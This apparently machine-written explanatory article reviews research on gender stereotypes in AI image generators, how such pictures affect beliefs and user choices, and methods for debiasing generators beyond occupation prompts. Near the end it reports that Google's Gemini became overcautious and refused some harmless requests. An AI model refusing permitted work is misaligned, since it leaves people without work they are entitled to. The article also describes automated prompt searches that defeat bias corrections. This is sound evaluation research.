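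Children who saw the swapped toys were more flexible about who can play with which toys and about whom they would choose as a playmate. Among children who saw the traditional version, boys were more accepting than girls of excluding a child because of gender. The pictures had no detectable effect on which toys the children wanted for themselves, which were mostly those traditionally meant for their own gender.

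That last result is only weak evidence that there is no effect. With about 40 children in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. This one also had no group that saw a neutral picture, so the swapped toys may have made children more flexible, or the traditional ones may have made them less so.

Longer exposure to other media has also changed children's views. Spinner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 111 primary-school children spent four weeks with books whose female main characters behaved in atypical ways. Afterwards, the children named more activities and jobs as suitable for women. In another experiment, children watched three minutes of toy commercials that showed either only boys or only girls playing. Those who saw the less traditional version, with girls, were more likely to say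 that toys were for both boys and girls, and the effect was stronger for boys.

Most of this evidence, like the reduction in Sim and colleagues' first study, concerns pictures or stories that go against a stereotype. It gives some reason to think that such pictures can make children's ideas about gender less rigid, but it doesn't establish that a few more stereotypical pictures will make those ideas more rigid, since children already see plenty of them.

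Research on colour mostly measures what children like rather than how pictures affect them. Weisgram, Fulcher and Dinella (2014) found that boys preferred masculine toys to feminine ones, and that girls disliked masculine toys in masculine colours more than any other combination of toy and colour. Spinner and colleagues cite evidence that boys increasingly avoid pink as they get older, with no similar sign that girls avoid blue. If a generator gives girls pink toys, the colour could therefore discourage boys from wanting them, but this is a guess because neither finding involved generated pictures.

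### Small effects over a long time

No experiment appears to have tested whether ordinary exposure to generated pictures of everyday life changes people's beliefs. According to In-Mind, researchers know much more about what these models produce than about how the output affects users. The gap extends beyond pictures. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested generated character descriptions in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* because nobody had shown that using generative AI makes people's stereotypes stronger than they were before.

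The main reason to expect an effect is that people may see the same stereotypes repeatedly. According to cultivation theory, which researchers developed to explain the influence of television, people who repeatedly see the same themes come to believe that the real world is like that. Researchers can't test this in a session of a few minutes. It is also unclear how much generated pictures would add to the stereotypes people already see in advertising and films.

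The effect may also depend on the activity. Most adults know from experience who does the laundry in their own home, and a few pictures are unlikely to change their minds. They may have a much vaguer idea of who plays video games or volunteers, so pictures could influence them more.

Detecting a small effect would take a large study. Sim and colleagues planned for about 176 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 as reliably would take nearly 1,600 per group. Participants would also need to see the pictures over weeks, mixed in with other material, as people do online.

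Television viewing would be a good topic for a study of how generated pictures affect people's beliefs. Researchers could ask participants what percentage of viewers are women and compare the answers with the true figure of about half. If people who had seen the generators' usual pictures gave lower estimates than people who had seen balanced ones, the usual pictures would have made their estimates less accurate. Measuring accuracy would avoid the dispute over whether a stereotype is harmful, at least for that outcome.

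### Choosing among stereotyped pictures

People who use image generators choose which pictures to keep and share, which affects what other people see. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied these choices in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. They collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and found that the tools offered more stereotyped pictures of gender and race than unstereotyped ones. They then ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults.

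According to *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, people were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when the tool offered more of them. Their existing biases also influenced what they chose. Offering fewer stereotyped pictures reduced biased choices, and the researchers conclude that it can also reduce biased beliefs.

If a tool offers four pictures of a person gaming, and each has a 9% chance of showing a woman, the average share that Girrbach and colleagues found, about 69% of such sets will contain no women. A user who would happily have chosen a picture of a woman then can't do so without asking for more pictures or changing the prompt.

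A user's existing bias adds to the imbalance in the pictures. A user who is twice as likely to pick any given picture of a man as any given picture of a woman would pick a man 86% of the time from a set of three men and one woman, and 67% of the time from a set of two men and two women. Balancing the set therefore reduces the imbalance in choices but doesn't remove it if the user's preferences stay the same.

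In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked 525 people how an image generator should show women and men at work. The most popular answer, at 44%, was to match the real proportions. Another 32% wanted equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted pictures that go against the stereotype, and 1% wanted exaggerated differences. Women who had seen balanced or untypical pictures tended to favour equal numbers, while women who had seen only objects tended to favour the real proportions. Most men favoured the real proportions whatever they had seen.

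People who prefer accuracy in principle may still choose a less accurate picture. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) often favoured pictures they found relatable or attractive over ones that matched the prompt more accurately. Some also worried that generated pictures would make stereotypes worse.

Telling people that the pictures were stereotyped had a limited effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Participants sometimes corrected their choices when they considered the stereotype harmful, but they kept choosing stereotypes that they considered harmless. A warning might therefore have little effect on whether users choose a picture of a woman baking or a man mowing a lawn, which many would consider harmless. Changing which pictures the tool offers doesn't require users to see the stereotypes as harmful.

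## Whether corrections made for occupations carry over to everyday prompts

A corrected model is an image generator that developers have changed, by retraining or at run time, to draw genders more evenly. Researchers have built and tested most corrections with lists of jobs. For a prompt such as "a person mowing the lawn", such a correction might never take effect, or it might be too weak to outweigh the activity's gender cue.

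### Retraining, steering and added instructions

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues retrain part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a chosen mix of genders. The program repeats three steps:

1. The model draws a batch of 24 pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender of the face in each.
2. The program works out which faces would have to change for the batch to match the target with the least overall change.
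3. It adjusts the text encoder so that the faces move toward their assigned genders.

If a batch of ten images shows eight men and two women and the target is an even split, the program reassigns roughly three of the men to female, starting with those whose faces the classifier scored as least clearly male. A penalty also keeps each image similar to the one the original model generates from the same starting noise.

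The researchers trained the model on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average gap between the percentages of men and women fell from 67 to 23 points, or from about 84:16 to 62:38 for a typical prompt. With 60 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 10 points by chance.

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffLens, a method that changes a trained model's internal activity while it generates an image but leaves its weights unchanged. DiffLens uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activity in one layer as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. DiffLens ranks these features by how strongly each affects a classifier's estimate of gender. For each image, it picks a gender at random and multiplies that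 gender's main features by about 1.4 to 1.5.

Their Stable Diffusion test covered only doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 pictures of each. The average distance from an even split fell from 0.564 to 0.046, or from roughly 90:10 to 53:47.

A third approach uses written instructions. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lookup table of concepts known to be biased, such as "firefighter". If a prompt contains one, the program steers the picture either toward "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, choosing at random with equal odds. The user's prompt stays the same. In tests on about 150 occupations, the median female share came within four percentage points of 50%, both for jobs that had leaned male and for jobs that had leaned female. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct, probably because the word also names a machine. Prompts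 about objects could have a similar problem, since generators often draw the object without a recognisable person.

These methods differ in which prompts they affect. Fair Diffusion uses a lookup table of occupations, so it would not correct a prompt about mowing a lawn until someone added an entry for it. DiffLens can steer any prompt. Retraining changes the text encoder for every prompt, but its effect on an unfamiliar prompt is hard to predict. FairPro, the method from Park and colleagues, needs no table because a language model writes new instructions for each prompt.

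### From jobs to sports

Shen and colleagues came closest to testing a correction on hobbies. They retrained the model on four kinds of prompt at once, including 250 prompts of the form "a person playing" followed by a sport or similar activity, such as yoga or kickboxing. The table gives the average gap between men and women, in percentage points, for prompts not used in training.

| Kind of prompt | Training prompts | Test prompts | Gap before | Gap after |
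|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 1,000 | 50 | 67 | 23 |
| Sports | 250 | 50 | 56 | 37 |
| Occupations with a style or context | 150 | 19 | 41 | 31 |
| Descriptions of people | 40 | 10 | 37 | 18 |

The correction helped with sports, but only about half as much as with occupations. A typical sports prompt went from about 78:22 to 69:31. Sports may be harder to correct, or the model may have needed more sports prompts in training. The experiment shows that a correction can carry over from some sports to others, but not whether training on jobs alone would have helped with sports.

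The researchers also gave more varied prompts, most of which still named a role, to models trained only on job titles. For one such model, the gap fell from 87 to 17 points for a bartender making a mint julep at a named hotel, but only from 76 to 59 for "portrait of a flamenco dancer". They then looked at six pictures for each of 19 prompts from real users. For one prompt, which asked for a painting of a woman, a larger set of pictures showed more Asian women than before but no similar increase in Black or Indian women. They concluded that fairer pictures for general prompts would require training on a wider range of prompts.

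A correction can fail when only the wording of the prompt changes. An earlier method, debiasVL, removes gendered directions from the encoded text. When Shen and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their own list of training occupations, it reduced the gender gap from 61 to 38 points for prompts of the form "A photo of a [job]". For "a photo of the face of a [job], a person", it raised the gap from 67 to 98 points, so nearly every prompt produced images of only one gender.

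There is some evidence that a correction can carry over from a general prompt to specific ones. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a correction learned from one prompt, "a photo of a person". It reduced gender skew for occupation prompts and beat an earlier method on three of four. The correction is promising for everyday scenes, but the reported test covers only occupations.

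Other recent evaluations also rely on jobs. *FairImagen* (2025) uses 120 professions and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses 83. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tests the newer generator FLUX with professions such as carpenter and judge. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) comes a little closer to hobbies, because its 34 test prompts include skateboarders, surfers and four other kinds of athlete. No published correction appears to have been tested on the activity, place and object prompts from Girrbach and colleagues.

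### Searching for prompts that defeat a correction

Plitsis and colleagues ran their automatic prompt search on two corrected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one retrained with Shen and colleagues' method and one using DiffLens. The table compares both with the uncorrected model. The standard prompts use Shen and colleagues' 50 test occupations, and the search results are for the stronger setting (λ = 100).

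| Prompts and gender counted | Uncorrected | Retrained | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts, men | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model, men | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model asked to favour men, men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search for men, men | 91% | 76% | 67% |
| Written by a language model, women | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Search for women, women | 66% | 42% | 71% |

An average near 50% is weak evidence of balance, because jobs drawn mostly as men and jobs drawn mostly as women can cancel out. On the standard prompts, the uncorrected model gave 53% men, although its average gap for a single occupation was 67 points. The retrained model gave 49%, and the gaps for individual occupations also shrank, which shows that it did improve. DiffLens overshot, with 69% women, though it had come close to an even split on its own four occupations.

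The search found prompts that brought back a male majority on both corrected models. In sample pictures from the retrained model, for example, a "bespectacled scientist in a modern laboratory, surrounded by beakers and complex equipment" produced only men, while a "futuristic lab scientist" with a lab coat and goggles produced only women.

The search for men raised their share by 23 percentage points on DiffLens and 22 on the uncorrected model. In log-odds, however, the increase over the language model's ordinary prompts was about 1.5 on the uncorrected model, 0.9 on DiffLens and 0.8 on the retrained model. Both corrections therefore seem to have weakened the effect of modifiers without removing it. The search for women had little effect on the retrained model, raising their share only from 36% to 42%.

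Searched prompts are close to a worst case. The language model's ordinary prompts better reflect what users might see, and on these the retrained model drew 59% men, a fairly mild imbalance.

All of these prompts named occupations, with modifiers added. They show that the corrections can fail outside the wording used to test them, but they don't directly test hobbies or places. The searches for activities, places and objects used only the uncorrected model.

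### A test set that includes daily activities

*FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated corrections on a wider range of subjects. A language model wrote 2,000 prompts, which people then checked. The prompts cover ten domains, including sports, daily activities, personality traits, health care and finance, and half of them formed the test set. One prompt about daily activities describes a teenager repairing a car in a driveway.

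Their own correction, also called FairGen, needs no list of biased concepts. A language model writes a female and a male version of each prompt, and the program steers the picture using the difference between the noise predictions for the two versions. A memory groups similar prompts and records the genders drawn so far. If earlier pictures of people mowing lawns showed seven men and three women, the program would steer the next one toward a woman. This keeps the balance closer to even than choosing each gender by coin toss, which would give fewer than three or more than seven women in ten pictures about 11% of the time.

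Steering only in the first quarter of the denoising steps left a bias score of 0.496, compared with 0.231 for steering only in a quarter in the middle. The later steps apparently undo early steering, which fits the evidence that gender settles partway through denoising. The memory also reduces users' privacy because it stores numerical representations of their prompts.

The next table shows how much each correction reduced the gender bias score on a standard set of occupations and on the broader set.

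| Correction | Occupations | Broad set, Stable Diffusion 2 | Broad set, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words added to the prompt | 20% | 31% | 34% |
| Retraining | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Fair Diffusion | 34% | 3% | 38% |
| FairGen | 80% | 69% | 63% |

Fair Diffusion did badly on the broad set only with Stable Diffusion 2. Kang and colleagues stress this failure and attribute it to the more complex prompts. But with Stable Diffusion XL, Fair Diffusion did slightly better on the broad set than on occupations, and the two simpler corrections did no worse on the broad set than on occupations with either generator. These results are mildly encouraging about prompts beyond job titles.

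These results give much less information about sports and daily activities, because the scores combine all ten domains. Suppose the domains are equally large and FairGen scored 0.160 on eight of them, as it did on the occupation set. Its overall score of 0.231 on Stable Diffusion 2 would then imply an average of about 0.52 for the other two, sports and daily activities, only 30% below the uncorrected 0.734. Many of the prompts also name a role, and the published example for sports is about an athletics coach, which is a job.

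Under the stated formula, the score can't exceed 0.5 when the target is an even split, yet the uncorrected models score above 0.7. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods but don't reliably indicate the shares of men and women.

### Changes to clothes and backgrounds

A correction can balance the genders and still make the pictures worse. Shen and colleagues noticed some unnatural skin and noisier cartoons. Retraining on four kinds of prompt at once also seemed to produce more faces that blend male and female features. When they retrained the denoising network instead of the text encoder, the classifier labeled some pictures as the intended gender though they still looked like the other gender to a person, so automatic counts can overstate the improvement.

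The effect on clothes is less clear. When a picture has to switch gender, retraining for gender penalizes changes outside the face five times as strongly as changes to the face. This should help a woman keep the suit that the original model would have given a man. Fair Diffusion and FairGen instead steer toward the generator's own representation of a woman. Since generators show women in dresses more often and men in ties more often, the women these methods add could wear stereotyped clothes.

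Friedrich and colleagues report that Fair Diffusion makes only minor changes to the rest of the picture, and Kang and colleagues report unchanged backgrounds, but both base this on sample pictures. Shi and colleagues found that the features DiffLens adjusts include short hair, moustaches and side poses, so changing the gender may also change the pose. Their autoencoder doesn't fully preserve some backgrounds when it reconstructs a whole picture, but DiffLens avoids most of this problem by adding only the difference its adjustment makes.

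None of these studies counts garments or objects for men and women before and after the correction. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' garment counts with a corrected model would fill this gap for clothes.

### Which share to aim for

A correction also needs a target, which is usually an even split. Half of the pictures of "a person mowing the lawn" would then show women. The best justification for an even split is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to favour either gender. It also requires no statistics, so it works for places and objects too.

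The best argument for the **real-life share** is that pictures inform people about the world, and an even split would hide who does most of the housework. The real-life share was also the most popular choice among the people Sim and colleagues surveyed. For mowing, a target based on the closest US figures would be 34% women by time spent on lawn and garden care, or 45% by number of participants. A developer would have to choose between those measures, pick a country and repeat this for thousands of activities. For laundry, a real-life target would make the pictures more stereotyped than they are now.

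For mowing, making some correction matters more than choosing between these two targets. At the current female share of 3%, about 89% of sets of four pictures would contain no women. That figure would fall to 19% with a target of 34%, and to 6% with an even split.

Some methods can aim for an even split or for other proportions. In Fair Diffusion, the user can change the odds of each gender from 50:50 to, say, 70:30. Friedrich and colleagues also suggest temporarily over-representing a group, for example in advertising, to draw attention to discrimination. Shen and colleagues set a target of 25% older people for every occupation and reached 24.8% on average, but changing such a target means retraining the model. Kang and colleagues tested FairGen with six targets, from no men to all men, and its error stayed within a narrow range. These experiments applied one target to all prompts, whereas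 matching real life would require a different target for each activity.

The user's stated wish should come before either number, because the user knows what the picture is for. "A man mowing the lawn" should produce a man every time. According to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, many corrections overshoot, and the corrected model often has difficulty drawing a male doctor on request. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* therefore measures gender errors on prompts that specify a gender separately from skew on prompts that don't. When a prompt doesn't specify a gender, a tool could offer both men and women and let the user choose.

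A correction that ignores context can produce inaccurate images, as happened with Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people after users shared images of German soldiers from 1943 and American founding fathers with implausibly varied ethnicities. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious, refusing some harmless requests. Google began to restore pictures of people that August, with its Imagen 3 generator.

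The dispute was mainly about ethnicity, but a fixed instruction to vary gender could fail in the same way. Later evidence doesn't suggest that Google has settled on an even split. In Balestri's 2026 test, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women in 99% of pictures for the prompt "a person". The test can't show whether overcorrection caused this, or whether the same system would draw a woman mowing a lawn.
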